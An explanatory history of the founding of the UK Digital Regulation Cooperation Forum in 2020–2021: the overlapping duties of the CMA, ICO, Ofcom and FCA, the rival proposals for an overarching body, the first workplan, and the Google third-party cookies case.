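# The founding of the UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, 2020–2021

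## Three regulators with overlapping duties, and the launch of July 2020

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary network through which UK regulators coordinate their work on online services such as search engines, social media and video-sharing sites. Three regulators formed it on 1 July 2020: Ofcom for communications, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, became a full member in April 2021. No Act of Parliament created the Forum, and it has no powers of its own. People disagreed about whether such a body would be enough. Some reformers had already called for a new authority above the existing regulators, and during 2021 others argued that Parliament should make cooperation a legal duty.

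### Who regulated what in 2020

The CMA works across the whole economy, investigating mergers and markets and enforcing competition and consumer law. Its annual plan for 2019/20 describes its statutory duty as promoting competition "for the benefit of consumers". When the CMA (2020) published its next draft plan in January 2020, it had 18 competition enforcement cases, seven consumer cases and 22 merger investigations open. It also had one market study under way, on online platforms.

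Ofcom regulated communications. The summary of its annual report for 2019 to 2020 lists television, radio, video-on-demand, fixed-line phones, mobiles, post and the airwaves that wireless devices use, but not social networks or search engines.

The ICO enforced the law on personal data, chiefly the Data Protection Act 2018 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), along with freedom of information law. Like the CMA, it was not limited to one sector, and it regulated any organisation that handled personal data, from dentists to Google.

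These remits overlapped online, so one company could answer to three regulators for a single product. The regulators described the overlap in the DRCF's launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*. The CMA and Ofcom both dealt with competition in online services, and all three regulators protected consumers. The document lists only the ICO as responsible for information rights, meaning people's rights over data about them. It lists Ofcom as responsible for some types of online content and for news and media plurality, which is roughly the aim of keeping a range of independent voices in the media.

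Targeted advertising is an example of this overlap, and *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020), the final report of the CMA's market study, describes it in detail. Google was planning to phase out third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising firms follow a person from one website to another, in its Chrome browser. Removing them appears to improve privacy, which is the ICO's concern. But it could also weaken competition, which is the CMA's concern, because Google collects a great deal of data through its own services, while a rival advertising firm may have little besides cookies. Newspapers also sell advertising through intermediaries, the largest of which is Google. The CMA found that these intermediaries took at least 35% of the value of advertising bought from newspapers and other publishers. The finances of news organisations affect media plurality, which is part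 of Ofcom's work.

The CMA also worried about how the platforms were interpreting data protection law. *New regime needed to take on tech giants*, the CMA's press release on the study, raised the possibility that a large platform might share user data freely across its own businesses while refusing to share it with reputable outside firms. Remedies could also affect both competition and privacy, so a regulator that considered only one might well choose the wrong remedy. Giving rivals access to a platform's user data could help competition but weaken privacy somewhat, whereas forbidding the platform to combine data from its different services could help both.

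### The rules on their way

Much of the launch document's case for coordination rests on regulation that was not yet in force. The biggest piece was the government's plan to regulate online harms. The Online Harms White Paper of 2019 proposed making companies responsible for keeping UK users, particularly children, safer online. In February 2020 the government announced that it was "minded to" appoint Ofcom as the regulator, meaning that it was inclined to do so but had not decided. Ofcom began preparing anyway, and reported in September that the pandemic had not slowed this work (Ofcom, 2020). Ofcom's plan of work for 2021/22 records that the government had by then confirmed its intention to appoint Ofcom.

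Ofcom was closer to taking on another job, regulating video-sharing platforms based in the UK. The rules came from an EU law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. They require platforms to take appropriate measures to protect under-18s from content that might impair their physical, mental or moral development, according to the law firm CMS in *UK regulators outline roadmap for cooperation* (CMS Law-Now, 2021).

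Meanwhile, the ICO had written the Age Appropriate Design Code, which went before Parliament in June 2020 and covers how online services handle children's personal data. Gilbert + Tobin's *Too many regulators spoil digital regulation or more merrier* gives examples from the code's 15 standards, such as switching off location tracking that could reveal where a child is, setting privacy high by default, and avoiding design tricks that nudge children into giving up more data. A UK-based video app popular with teenagers would fall under both sets of rules. Ofcom would look at what the app showed its users, and the ICO would look at the data it collected about them. Another law firm's report, Hunton's *ICO Teams Up with CMA and Ofcom in Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, singles out platforms used by children as a reason for the Forum. The launch document puts a little less emphasis on children,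 mentioning them in connection with the white paper and the code.

The CMA also had new work, because in March 2020 the government had asked it to lead a Digital Markets Taskforce with ICO and Ofcom staff. The Taskforce was to advise on a competition regime for digital platforms along the lines set out in the Furman review, a 2019 expert report. The Forum was to be separate from the Taskforce but work closely with it.

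None of the new online duties was in force on 1 July 2020. The regulators were trying to align their approaches while the rules were still being drafted or awaiting approval, and so were easiest to change.

The regulators mentioned the end of "the EU transition arrangements" in their joint press release, Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well for consumers* (2020), but the launch document does not mention Brexit. The UK had left the EU in January 2020, but EU law continued to apply until the end of December. After that, the CMA would take on cases that had previously gone to the European Commission, and its draft plan for 2021/22 anticipated more merger cases and more competition enforcement. According to the market study, the ICO had already become the supervisory authority for Google's processing of UK users' data, and would probably become Facebook's when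 the transition ended. With UK regulators making more of these decisions, a disagreement between the CMA and the ICO would matter more than before.

### The launch and the six objectives

The Forum was launched with only a press release and a three-page document. Will Hayter of the CMA, Simon McDougall of the ICO and Kate Davies of Ofcom, all directors of policy, strategy or technology, spoke for it. McDougall was pleased that it "formalises our existing collaborative efforts", a modest but probably fair description. *Big Tech challenges pave way for unprecedented UK regulatory coordination* (2020), from the regulatory news service MLex, gives the Forum more weight, treating it as the "new twist" in the day's announcements and a sign of how deep the collaboration would go.

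The three regulators already cooperated in pairs and through the UK Regulators Network (UKRN). Ofcom and the ICO had tackled nuisance calls together for years, and WiredGov's *Ofcom confirms its work plan for 2016/17* mentions this work. The CMA and the ICO had worked together throughout the market study. MLex, however, called the extent of the collaboration "somewhat ambiguous". The regulators justified a further arrangement by saying that the "unique challenges" of online platforms required "an even greater level of regulatory cooperation", but they did not explain where the older arrangements had fallen short.

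The launch document sets six objectives, which come to this in plain words:

1. Keep regulation coherent. The regulators would talk openly and work jointly, so that their rules and enforcement fit together and consumers benefit across all the policy areas involved.
2. Inform policy. They would use their combined expertise to examine new problems and work out solutions that each could draw on in its own approach.
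3. Build capability. By pooling knowledge and resources, they would make sure that every member had the skills and tools to regulate digital markets.
4. Look ahead. They would develop a shared understanding of emerging digital trends and use it in setting strategy.
5. Promote innovation by exchanging knowledge and experience. This includes innovation by the regulators themselves, in how they regulate.
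6. Work with regulators abroad, trading information and good practice on digital markets.

Only the first objective deals directly with the risk that the regulators' actions will clash. The rest are mostly about learning, from each other or from people elsewhere. None of the objectives has a deadline or a measure of success, and the document contains no procedure for settling a disagreement. The CMA was more ambitious in its market study, writing that the Forum would ensure that "synergies and tensions between different policy objectives are effectively managed", but it did not describe how.

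### Legal form

The DRCF launch document describes the Forum as "a non-statutory body", so no Act sets out its existence, duties or powers. The Forum also takes no decisions of its own, and it gives the regulators in it no "formal advice or direction". The word "formal" leaves room for members to advise one another in conversation, but the Forum could not issue instructions or opinions that a regulator had to consider.

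If the CMA and the ICO had disagreed about Google's plans for cookies, they could have debated the issue at the Forum and commissioned joint research. If they still disagreed, each would have decided under its own statute, as it would have before the Forum launched in July 2020.

The Forum undertook to engage regularly with the government and to invite "a relevant DCMS Director General" to meetings from time to time. DCMS, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, was responsible for digital policy, and a director general was one of its most senior civil servants. The document gave that official no authority over the Forum or its members. The Forum also expected to cooperate with other regulators and networks, and the FCA took part as an observer in the first year.

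### The market study published the same day

The CMA released its market study on the morning of the launch, and some lawyers have treated the Forum as one of the study's results. A market study examines how well a whole market is working, without accusing any firm of breaking the law. This one took a year and ran to 437 pages. The CMA estimated that advertisers had spent about £14 billion on digital advertising in the UK in 2019, around 80% of it with Google and Facebook. Google had more than 90% of the £7.3 billion search advertising market, and Facebook had more than half of the £5.5 billion display advertising market. The CMA concluded that its existing powers were not enough to deal with the problems it had found. It could have opened a market investigation, which would have allowed it to impose remedies by order, but it chose to press for legislation first. The government had accepted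 the Furman review's main recommendations in March, and the pandemic made it a bad time to burden businesses with an investigation.

CMS's *The end of the beginning*, written the following week, counts the formation of the Forum among the study's recommendations. CMS Law-Now repeated this in March 2021, stating that the regulators had formed the Forum "following the CMA's recommendations". *CMA Signals New Path for UK Clamp Down on Big Tech*, on the legal news site JD Supra, connects the two more loosely, presenting the Forum as part of a framework for addressing the study's conclusions.

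The study's own list of recommendations does not bear CMS out. There are four, all addressed to the government and all about what new legislation should contain. The CMA wanted:

- an enforceable code of conduct for the most powerful platforms funded by advertising
- a Digital Markets Unit to decide which platforms the code covered and to maintain it
- powers for that unit to enforce the code and amend its principles
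- powers for it to intervene more deeply, for example over access to data, default settings or the separation of businesses

The recommendations of the CMA's digital advertising market study did not include a forum of regulators. Ministers answered them by announcing a Digital Markets Unit in the *Government response to the CMA digital advertising market study*, which does not mention a forum either.

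The Forum appears in the report's last chapter, on the CMA's own further work, where the CMA wrote, "We have today announced the establishment" of the Forum. The three regulators announced it on the day the report came out, so they were not acting on the report's published advice. The launch document does not mention the study, and the joint press release lists it only in the notes, as one of several recent developments. Allen & Overy's *CMA calls for new UK regulatory regime for online platforms* more accurately describes the Forum as a further step that the regulators had taken to strengthen coordination.

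CMS was right, however, that the two were connected, since the study supplied some of the Forum's first business. The same chapter sets out a programme of joint work by the CMA and the ICO for the Forum to oversee. The two regulators were to work out a response to Google's plans for cookies and consider how a proposed "Fairness by Design" duty, which would make platforms present choices about data fairly, might fit with the existing duty to build data protection into products. They would also look at whether remedies based on data could work in other platform markets. In a statement carried by WiredGov, the ICO welcomed the prospect of working with the CMA and Ofcom through the Forum.

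A year of working through these questions with the ICO could easily have also persuaded the CMA that it needed a standing arrangement, but the launch papers do not record who first proposed the Forum, or when. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21* (2021) mentions the launch as part of its efforts towards "greater coherence across regulation of digital markets", a purpose much wider than advertising.

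## The case for a new body: the Furman review and the proposed Digital Authority

In March 2019, sixteen months before the Forum launched, two groups recommended new bodies for the digital world within four days of each other. An expert panel led by the economist Jason Furman wanted a regulator that would write competition rules for the largest platforms. A House of Lords committee wanted an authority above the existing regulators, with the power to instruct them. Doteveryone, a think tank, had published its own proposal in October 2018.

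### Why digital markets tip

The Digital Competition Expert Panel's *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), usually called the Furman review, starts from the observation that many digital markets "tip", meaning that once one firm is far enough ahead, it takes most of the market and becomes hard to dislodge. The panel put this down to several causes that reinforce one another.

Building a search engine is expensive, but serving one more user costs almost nothing, so the average cost falls as the firm grows. Users also generate data, which the firm can use to improve its service and attract more users, and advertising revenue, which it can reinvest. Large firms also benefit from network effects. A social network is worth more to each person as more of their friends join, and on an online marketplace, more buyers attract more sellers, who in turn attract more buyers. Leaving can also be difficult,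 since a user may lose photos or search history and a small business may lose its customer ratings. Many people stay with whatever their device offers first. Google reportedly paid Apple $1 billion to be the default search engine on the iPhone, although changing the setting takes little effort.

None of this makes a monopoly inevitable. Several online dating services coexist because people are happy to use more than one. The panel also acknowledged that the evidence on data was mixed, as some studies found that extra data eventually adds little. Some network effects come from design choices. Email works between rival providers because it uses open standards. Without them, everyone might have needed the same provider, and email would have looked like a natural monopoly.

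The panel thought competition between platforms was possible, but only if someone kept working on the conditions that cause markets to tip. It rejected the view that platforms were natural monopolies like electricity networks, for which the usual policy is to accept the monopoly and regulate its returns. It also rejected the view that ordinary competition law was enough, which would have made a new regulator unnecessary.

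### "Fragmented" powers and the Digital Markets Unit

The panel doubted that the existing regulators could do this work. The CMA could act against a firm that abused its dominance, but such cases took years and settled only narrow questions. It could block mergers, but no authority in any country had stopped any of the more than 400 acquisitions the five largest digital companies had made in ten years. The CMA could issue binding orders after a market investigation, as it had done to create Open Banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other firms, but it could not keep revising those orders as technology changed. Ofcom could set rules in advance, but only for powerful telecoms operators. The ICO oversaw a right to move personal data, but the panel expected this right to produce only limited switching.

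The Digital Competition Expert Panel therefore called the three regulators' powers "fragmented". This criticism concerned only their tools for promoting competition, and the panel's brief did not include examining whether the regulators contradicted one another on privacy or harmful content.

It recommended a Digital Markets Unit with three functions:

- **A code of conduct.** This would apply only to firms with "strategic market status", meaning lasting power over a bottleneck that other businesses must pass through to reach customers. An online marketplace could not, for example, suspend a rival seller to favour its own product.
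- **Data mobility and open standards.** The unit could require a platform to let people take their data to a competitor, or to make its service work with others, so that a user of one messaging app could write to a user of another.
- **Data openness.** Where a lack of data kept new firms out, the unit could make a platform share non-personal or anonymised data. The panel considered this the most intrusive of the tools and wanted the unit to use it cautiously.

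The panel hoped that companies would mostly cooperate, but it thought a purely voluntary scheme would fail because platforms would agree only to standards of little use to future rivals. This argument does not apply to voluntary cooperation between regulators, because regulators do not profit from keeping each other out of a market.

The panel was firm about the need for new powers but fairly flexible about who should hold them, and the unit could take three legal forms. Parliament could create a wholly independent body, which would have the most independence and focus but would need to build its own capacity. It could instead give the powers to a unit inside the CMA or Ofcom, which already had expertise and credibility. Or it could set up a legally separate subsidiary of either regulator, with its own board and chief executive.

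It left the choice to the government because other reforms under way might also need a regulator. Ministers were working on online harms, and the Cairncross Review, an inquiry into the future of journalism, had proposed codes of conduct between platforms and news publishers. If each review had picked its own institution, businesses could have faced several regulators with overlapping remits.

Legislation would take time, so the panel suggested in paragraph 2.110 that a "virtual" unit could start work first, "potentially through co-operation between the most relevant bodies". It could open market studies and test remedies for a statutory unit to take over later. This proposal resembles the Forum more than any other in the review, but the virtual unit was to be a temporary arrangement for competition policy, whereas the Forum had no end date and also covered privacy and content. The virtual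 unit was closer to the Digital Markets Unit, which the government set up inside the CMA in April 2021 without statutory powers. According to the UK government's *Digital Markets Unit non-statutory terms of reference*, the ICO, Ofcom and the FCA would join the group of officials to which the Digital Markets Unit reported.

The panel also called wider cooperation between regulators "essential" for sharing scarce data and digital skills and for keeping the rules consistent. It warned that competition policy, online harms policy and the proposed codes for publishers could conflict if the government developed them separately. It suggested that the ICO take on competition as an aim secondary to data protection. But it did not specify how the regulators should organise their cooperation.

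### The Digital Authority

In *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications counted more than a dozen regulators with some responsibility for the digital world and none with responsibility for all of it. Some problems fell to several regulators, while others, such as what users posted online, were no regulator's specific responsibility. Damian Tambini, an academic who gave evidence, argued that powerful international companies could play policymakers off against each other unless policy was coordinated.

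The committee proposed a Digital Authority with ten functions. It would continually review regulation and recommend new powers where it found gaps. It would have a centre of expertise to look ahead for emerging risks and a pool of expert investigators whom regulators could consult on particular cases. It would help regulators apply the law in line with the committee's ten principles, the first being that people should have the same protection online as offline. It would keep Parliament, the government and public bodies informed about technology, survey the public's attitudes and make sure regulators took them into account. The remaining functions were raising public awareness, engaging with the technology industry, upholding human rights and children's rights, and liaising with regulators abroad.

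Most of this is advisory, but the committee also wanted the authority to be "empowered to instruct regulators to address specific problems or areas". If a problem lay outside every regulator's remit, the authority would advise the government and Parliament to change the law. The committee conceded that these were significant powers, but said the problems caused by fragmented regulation were large and urgent enough to justify them.

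The chief executives of the relevant regulators would sit on the authority's board alongside independent members, one of whom would chair it. The authority would answer to a Cabinet Office minister because its work crossed departments. It would also report every quarter to Parliament, where a new joint committee of both Houses would monitor digital regulation. The design left some problems unresolved. Chief executives would help instruct their own organisations, and the committee that proposed the authority did not explain what a regulator should do if an instruction conflicted with its statutory duties.

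Two of the Forum's future members had been open to a new body. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, suggested to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications that a body could look out for emerging trends and help coordinate regulators. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom said that regulators already had ways of coordinating, but he saw "real attractions" in an overarching body, which could help with digital skills. In the evidence the committee reported, neither asked for a body that could give regulators orders.

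Ministers were less keen on the Digital Authority. The UK government published its response, *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), in May. When the Lords debated it in June, one peer called its treatment of the proposed body "a bit lukewarm" but granted that the government accepted some need for coordination, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report) Debate* (2019).

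### Doteveryone's Office for Responsible Technology

In May 2018, *Regulating for Responsible Technology* (Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, 2018) set out the think tank Doteveryone's initial, more radical proposal for an independent internet regulator. By October Doteveryone had changed its mind. After 48 interviews, its researchers concluded that a single "command-and-control" regulator for the whole internet could not work, because digital technology now affected every regulator's sector and such a body would eventually have to regulate everything.

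Doteveryone's *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology* proposed a new body that would strengthen existing regulators, inform the public and policymakers, and help people obtain redress when technology harmed them, including by mediating disputes that companies had failed to resolve. Doteveryone estimated that it would cost around £37 million a year, based on similar bodies.

A second post, Doteveryone's *The Office for Responsible Technology*, explains how the Office would help regulators. The Office would review their powers and resources and publish recommendations to Parliament. It would also provide shared expertise in areas such as cyber security and algorithm testing, since the UK had about 90 regulators and could not expect each to compete with technology companies for specialists.

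Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its browser shows how the three proposed bodies differ. The Digital Markets Unit could have told Google how to behave if the company had come under its code. The Digital Authority could have instructed the CMA and the ICO to deal with the matter, but could not have given Google orders itself. The Office for Responsible Technology could have lent the two regulators its expertise and told Parliament if their powers were inadequate. The government could have created both the Digital Markets Unit, to regulate companies, and the Digital Authority, to direct regulators.

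### What the Forum owed to Furman

The documented link between the Furman review and the Forum is the Digital Markets Taskforce, which the CMA led with ICO and Ofcom staff. The Forum's launch document does not mention the review. In the Taskforce's terms of reference, the UK government's *Digital markets taskforce* (2020), ministers told it to "build on, rather than re-run" the review and to consider how the review's proposals could work in practice. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Digital Markets Taskforce calls for information to shape new competition law* (2020), the CMA formally launched the Taskforce on 1 July 2020. The Forum was launched the same day.

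The founders knew the review well and were working on its proposals together, but that does not show that they took the idea of the Forum from it. The panel's remarks about sharing scarce skills resemble the Forum's objective of pooling knowledge and resources, but the Lords committee and Doteveryone had made similar suggestions. If anything, the Forum's objectives are closer to the functions of the proposed Digital Authority, which would also have looked ahead, gathered expertise and dealt with regulators abroad. In October 2021 the Forum told the Lords committee that it shared the committee's view on the importance of coordination, "which is why, last year, we established the DRCF". This is weak evidence of where the idea came from, since the Forum wrote it more than a year after its founding and was about to reject the committee's main proposal.

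The Digital Markets Taskforce published *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets* in December 2020. The report's chapter on a coherent regulatory landscape starts from the point that "digital" is not a sector, because businesses across the economy use digital technology. A new competition regime would therefore have to fit with data protection, online harms policy and the regulation of individual sectors. The Taskforce wanted the Digital Markets Unit to be able to exchange confidential information with other regulators. For example, the unit could tell the ICO about data protection problems it found, and the ICO could pass on competition problems.

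It also recommended that the government consider sharing the Digital Markets Unit's main powers with Ofcom and the FCA. Ofcom might then set a code of conduct for a messaging service such as WhatsApp, and the FCA might set one for a payment service. The unit would decide which regulator took the lead. It would also explore creating an international network of competition and consumer agencies, modelled on the "colleges" in which financial regulators jointly supervise the largest global banks.

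The Digital Markets Taskforce left much of the detail to the Forum, which was already working with the government on coordination. The Forum would consider how regulators should manage conflicts between policy objectives, and whether they needed duties to consult each other, shared objectives or some other mechanism. Under the Taskforce's plan, the Forum would work on relations between regulators alongside a new statutory regulator, the Digital Markets Unit, which would have powers over companies.

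### The Forum's reply to proposals for an overarching body

*Embedding coherence and cooperation in the fabric of digital regulators*, a 2021 paper in which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's three founders advised DCMS on cooperation, makes three main objections to the Digital Authority and Doteveryone's Office. A new body would need expertise that the regulators already had, so the two might duplicate each other's work. If it dealt only with digital matters, it might miss connections with traditional sectors. Extra layers of decision-making might also slow regulation down and leave companies less certain of the rules. The Forum's *written evidence (DRG0019)*, sent to the Lords committee in October 2021, develops these objections and adds that regulators would still have to coordinate with one another, as well as with the new authority.

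The objection about expertise has some force, because data scientists were scarce and the authority would have been competing with the regulators to recruit them. But the committee had proposed a pool of investigators for regulators to share, and a small regulator with no specialists of its own would have had no expertise to duplicate. The objection applies best to the Forum's own members, which were large and, by their own account, already had extensive expertise.

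A single regulator for everything digital might supervise online banking without knowing much about banks. Losing touch with traditional sectors in this way would be a serious fault, and Doteveryone had dropped the idea of a single regulator for a related reason. The objection is much weaker against the Digital Authority, which would have left banking with the FCA and whose board would have consisted largely of the regulators' own chief executives.

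The Forum was right that the authority would have added a layer, and therefore more coordination, but it gave no example or estimate of the delay. Fragmented regulation can also be slow, when a problem falls between two regulators and neither takes it up. Neither side offered evidence on which delay would be longer.

The Forum came closer to meeting the committee's concern about gaps, because its members planned to look for them together. They could not extend their own remits to fill a gap, but the Digital Authority could not have done so either and would have had to ask for legislation. However, the Forum had only four members, while the committee had counted more than a dozen regulators. The Forum replied that each member already answered to Parliament and that it would publish its plans and report on progress every year, but this still left no one answerable to Parliament for digital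 regulation as a whole.

The objections leave open how regulators would settle a disagreement if no one could instruct them. In both the 2021 paper and the evidence to the Lords, the Forum listed the Digital Authority's purposes as building capacity, looking ahead and overseeing regulation, but left out the power to instruct. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered this power central. In *Digital regulation*, published in December 2021, it contrasted its own proposal with the Forum, which was not a statutory body and so had "no power to direct its members".

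## The case for voluntary cooperation: the first-year plan and the entry of the FCA

The regulators defended the choice of a voluntary forum largely on grounds of speed. Davies (2021), in *The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, explained that Ofcom and its partners "wanted to act now" and had therefore made the Forum voluntary. Davies, who had spoken for Ofcom at the launch, also gave a reason for going beyond the older arrangements, which the launch papers had not. The regulators were used to working in pairs on one or two issues, but social media raised questions of privacy, competition and content together.

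When the Lords debated the Communications and Digital Committee's report in July 2022, a minister likewise said that the government valued the Forum's agility, and cited evidence from Chris Philp, a former digital economy minister, that it could work much faster than a statutory body. The government also feared that a body overseeing other regulators would make it less clear who was responsible for what, at a time when the regulators' remits were already changing.

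The timetable supports the regulators' case for voluntary cooperation as far as setting up the Forum goes. According to the DRCF's *Plan of work for 2022 to 2023* (2022), the Digital Markets Unit still existed only "in shadow form" in April 2022, and ministers had only recently published the Online Safety Bill, which named Ofcom as regulator. A coordinating body that needed its own Act might have waited just as long. But creating the Forum quickly did not guarantee quick results. Its launch document set no deadlines, though its first workplan set a few.

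### The workplan of March 2021

The three founders published the DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021) on 10 March 2021, calling it a "step change" in their cooperation. It has three priority areas:

- responding to developments in industry and technology, through four joint projects and a shared effort to spot new technologies early
- joining up regulation where regimes overlap, chiefly data protection with competition law, and the children's code with the rules for video-sharing platforms
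- building skills, by finding ways to share knowledge and specialist staff

To support this work, the regulators planned to meet jointly with companies and overseas authorities where possible. They would also build up the Forum with a dedicated secretariat, secure shared IT and a review of their information-sharing agreements.

For the four joint projects, the regulators planned to form single teams as far as possible, consult outsiders jointly, and publish their findings together. A company could then explain its technology to one team instead of three or four.

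The project on design frameworks dealt with rules that make firms build protections into a service from the start. Data protection law already required this for personal data. The government was preparing a voluntary "safety by design" framework, and the CMA had proposed a "fairness by design" duty. A start-up could have faced three sets of design principles for one sign-up page. The DRCF proposed a working group of regulators, government and industry experts to see how the frameworks fitted together, a public store of research, and trials of practical tools with companies.

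The regulators wanted to better understand how digital services funded by advertising affect people. Because these services earn money from attention, they have a reason to collect more data and may also have a reason to show harmful content that keeps people watching. The regulators planned workshops on how data collection, online safety, media plurality and competition affect one another, and intended to work where appropriate with the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's own regulator.

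End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. It protects privacy and security but makes it harder to oversee how people use a service. The DRCF was also concerned that encryption might hinder competition by making it harder for rival services to work together and so for users to switch. The regulators promised only a workshop and a published summary with priorities for later work, a cautious start on a subject where their objectives could easily conflict.

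### Algorithmic processing

The plan's main work on AI was its project on algorithmic processing, the automated handling of data. The regulators acknowledged that algorithms save people time and money by recommending products and selecting content, but they also listed several possible harms. Algorithms might narrow the range of products shoppers see, steer people towards harmful content or addictive behaviour, or use personal data for purposes other than the one it was provided for. They might also treat people unfairly, particularly vulnerable people, or weaken competition. These systems were becoming harder to inspect, and people often did not notice when they were in use.

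Each regulator had already studied part of the problem. The CMA had published a paper on how algorithms could affect competition and consumers, the ICO had written guidance on explaining decisions made by AI, and Ofcom had looked at the use of AI to moderate online content. The FCA was working with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on making AI more transparent. The project was meant to bring this work together.

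The DRCF planned first to identify where common principles or tools would help. The regulators would then hold joint events with companies and other outsiders in the third quarter of 2021. In the fourth quarter they would publish a report with "a vision" for the tools, resources and approaches that regulators needed to assess and audit algorithms. Possible topics included "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users' choices, and standards for auditing algorithms used by firms.

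The regulators also hoped to reduce duplication, which they said tends to hurt smaller businesses most. They gave the example of impact assessments, in which a firm works out in advance what harm a system might do. None of the three steps would have placed new requirements on companies.

### Google's cookies: a worked example

The overlap between privacy and competition was most pressing in Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. In January 2020 Google said it would do so within two years and replace the cookies with a set of browser tools called the Privacy Sandbox, which it said would allow targeted advertising with more privacy. The CMA received complaints and opened a formal competition investigation in January 2021.

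The CMA had to consider what would happen to Google's rivals. Newspapers and independent advertising firms relied on third-party cookies because advertisers pay more to reach a reader they know something about. The CMA and ICO's *Competition and data protection in digital markets* (2021) cites a Google trial in which publishers that could not offer personalised advertising, while competing against others that could, lost around 70% of their revenue in the short run. The trial does not show what would happen if everyone lost cookies at once, but the CMA worried that Google would lose less than its rivals.

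In a later decision, the CMA (2025) set out three concerns about the original plan. Google might keep the ability to track users while others lost it. It might favour its own advertising business by moving important functions into Chrome, where outsiders could not scrutinise them. It might also deny Chrome's users a real choice about how their data was used for advertising. This last concern is close to a privacy concern, although the competition regulator raised it.

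The ICO had good reason to want the old system to change. In 2019 it had reported on real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which companies bid to show a person an advertisement. Companies were repeatedly sharing extremely detailed profiles of people, without many of them knowing, and nobody could guarantee what happened to the data afterwards. Some firms also set advertising cookies without the legally required consent. The ICO could hardly ask Google to preserve these practices for the sake of competition, but it also had to check that Google's replacement tools complied with the law.

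The CMA and ICO rejected the idea that, as a general rule, personal data is safer when it stays inside one large company than when it passes between separate ones. If that were true, privacy law would favour the largest platforms, and the two regulators' aims would conflict. Data protection law makes no explicit distinction between data that a firm collects from its own users and data that it gets from others, and a transfer between two parts of Google must respect the same principles as a transfer between two unrelated firms. Each case needs its own assessment. This is probably the most useful part of the statement, because it put the ICO's authority behind a point that the CMA had raised in its market study.

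The ICO and CMA published the statement on 19 May 2021, and the DRCF's *ICO and CMA set out blueprint for cooperation in digital markets* (2021) calls it the first of its kind in the world. The regulators concluded that their objectives were "strongly aligned and complementary". Competition lets people leave a platform if they dislike its terms. Without it, someone whose friends are all on Facebook may have to accept personalised advertising. Privacy rules can also push firms to compete by developing services that need less personal data. The regulators expected to overcome any remaining tension by considering each case carefully and working closely together.

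The argument is persuasive where one remedy serves both aims but weaker where the aims conflict. The CMA and ICO said that any remedy giving rivals access to personal data should be necessary, proportionate and lawful, but they did not say how to decide which aim should take priority if a lawful remedy helped one and harmed the other.

The CMA's statutory powers settled the Chrome case. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google, which agreed to consult other firms, not to design the tools in favour of its own advertising business, and to limit its use of data once third-party cookies had been removed. Google also agreed to involve both the CMA and the ICO in developing the tools. Cooperation gave the ICO a part in designing the outcome, but the Forum had no power to bind Google. The Forum deserves only some of the credit for the cooperation between the CMA and the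 ICO, which began during the market study. Google gradually abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies. In April 2025 it decided to keep them without a new prompt for users, and the CMA released it from the commitments that October.

### Children's services and shared specialists

The ICO and Ofcom had a similar but less contentious overlap to manage. Ofcom's rules for video-sharing platforms applied from November 2020, and companies had until September 2021 to comply with the ICO's children's code. The regulators promised to explain the two regimes to companies together and to consider whether joint guidance was necessary. According to the DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022), they held joint workshops with industry and policy groups, and worked together on guidance that each published separately. They also commissioned research on what children and parents thought of age assurance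 (ways of checking or estimating a user's age).

Supervising video apps that came under both regimes was harder. In April 2022, nearly eight months after the code took full effect, the DRCF was still finalising a framework for doing so and planned to test it on hypothetical scenarios.

The regulators' ideas for sharing specialists were more ambitious. They considered lending staff to one another, housing teams from different regulators together, recruiting data scientists jointly and creating a shared centre of excellence. The DRCF's press release on the workplan, *A joined-up approach to digital regulation*, also mentions specialist teams drawn from several regulators. The workplan committed the members only to working out what they needed and reviewing the options. By the end of the year they had held workshops and written detailed plans for recruitment, training and attracting graduates.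 The DRCF's account of the year mentions neither a centre of excellence nor shared offices.

### The FCA becomes a full member

The FCA moved from observer to full member of the DRCF on 1 April 2021. The DRCF said this was because financial institutions were increasingly online and the FCA was already dealing with digital regulation. The FCA had a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms could test new financial products under supervision, worked on open banking, and had contributed to the Digital Markets Taskforce.

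In a March 2021 blog post, *A step towards the pipe dream*, the law firm Linklaters welcomed the FCA's entry, having complained a week earlier that the Forum's founders had missed an opportunity to involve it. Adding a fourth member did not extend any regulator's powers beyond its own remit, and Linklaters repeated its earlier criticism that this limited what the Forum could do.

The first complaint was a little harsh, since the FCA had been attending as an observer and full members had no decisions to vote on. But the founders had written the first workplan mostly around their own concerns. For example, the encryption project was to examine the remits of the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, and neither of the two main pieces of work on overlapping rules involved the FCA.

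Online scams made the practical case for membership clearer. The FCA received more than 16,400 enquiries about possible scams between April and September 2021, about a third more than in the same months of 2020. A fake investment advertised on a social network would concern the FCA because of the investment and Ofcom because of its planned duties over the network. The DRCF reported close dialogue between the two regulators over the year and planned to continue it as Ofcom prepared to deal with illegal financial promotions.

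### What the first year delivered

The workplan contained four commitments with dates. The DRCF published its account of the year on 28 April 2022, along with its second workplan and two papers on algorithms.

| Commitment | When due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CMA and ICO statement on competition and data protection | First half of 2021 | Published on 19 May 2021 |
| Joint events on algorithms | Third quarter of 2021 | More than 20 events over the year |
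| Report on tools for assessing and auditing algorithms | Fourth quarter | Two papers on 28 April 2022 |
| Report on progress | After 12 months, so around 10 March 2022 | Published on 28 April 2022 |

The algorithm papers were four weeks late if the regulators meant the fourth quarter of the financial year, which ended in March, and almost four months late if they meant the calendar year. The financial year fits better with Davies's statement in November 2021 that consultation would continue "over the next few months".

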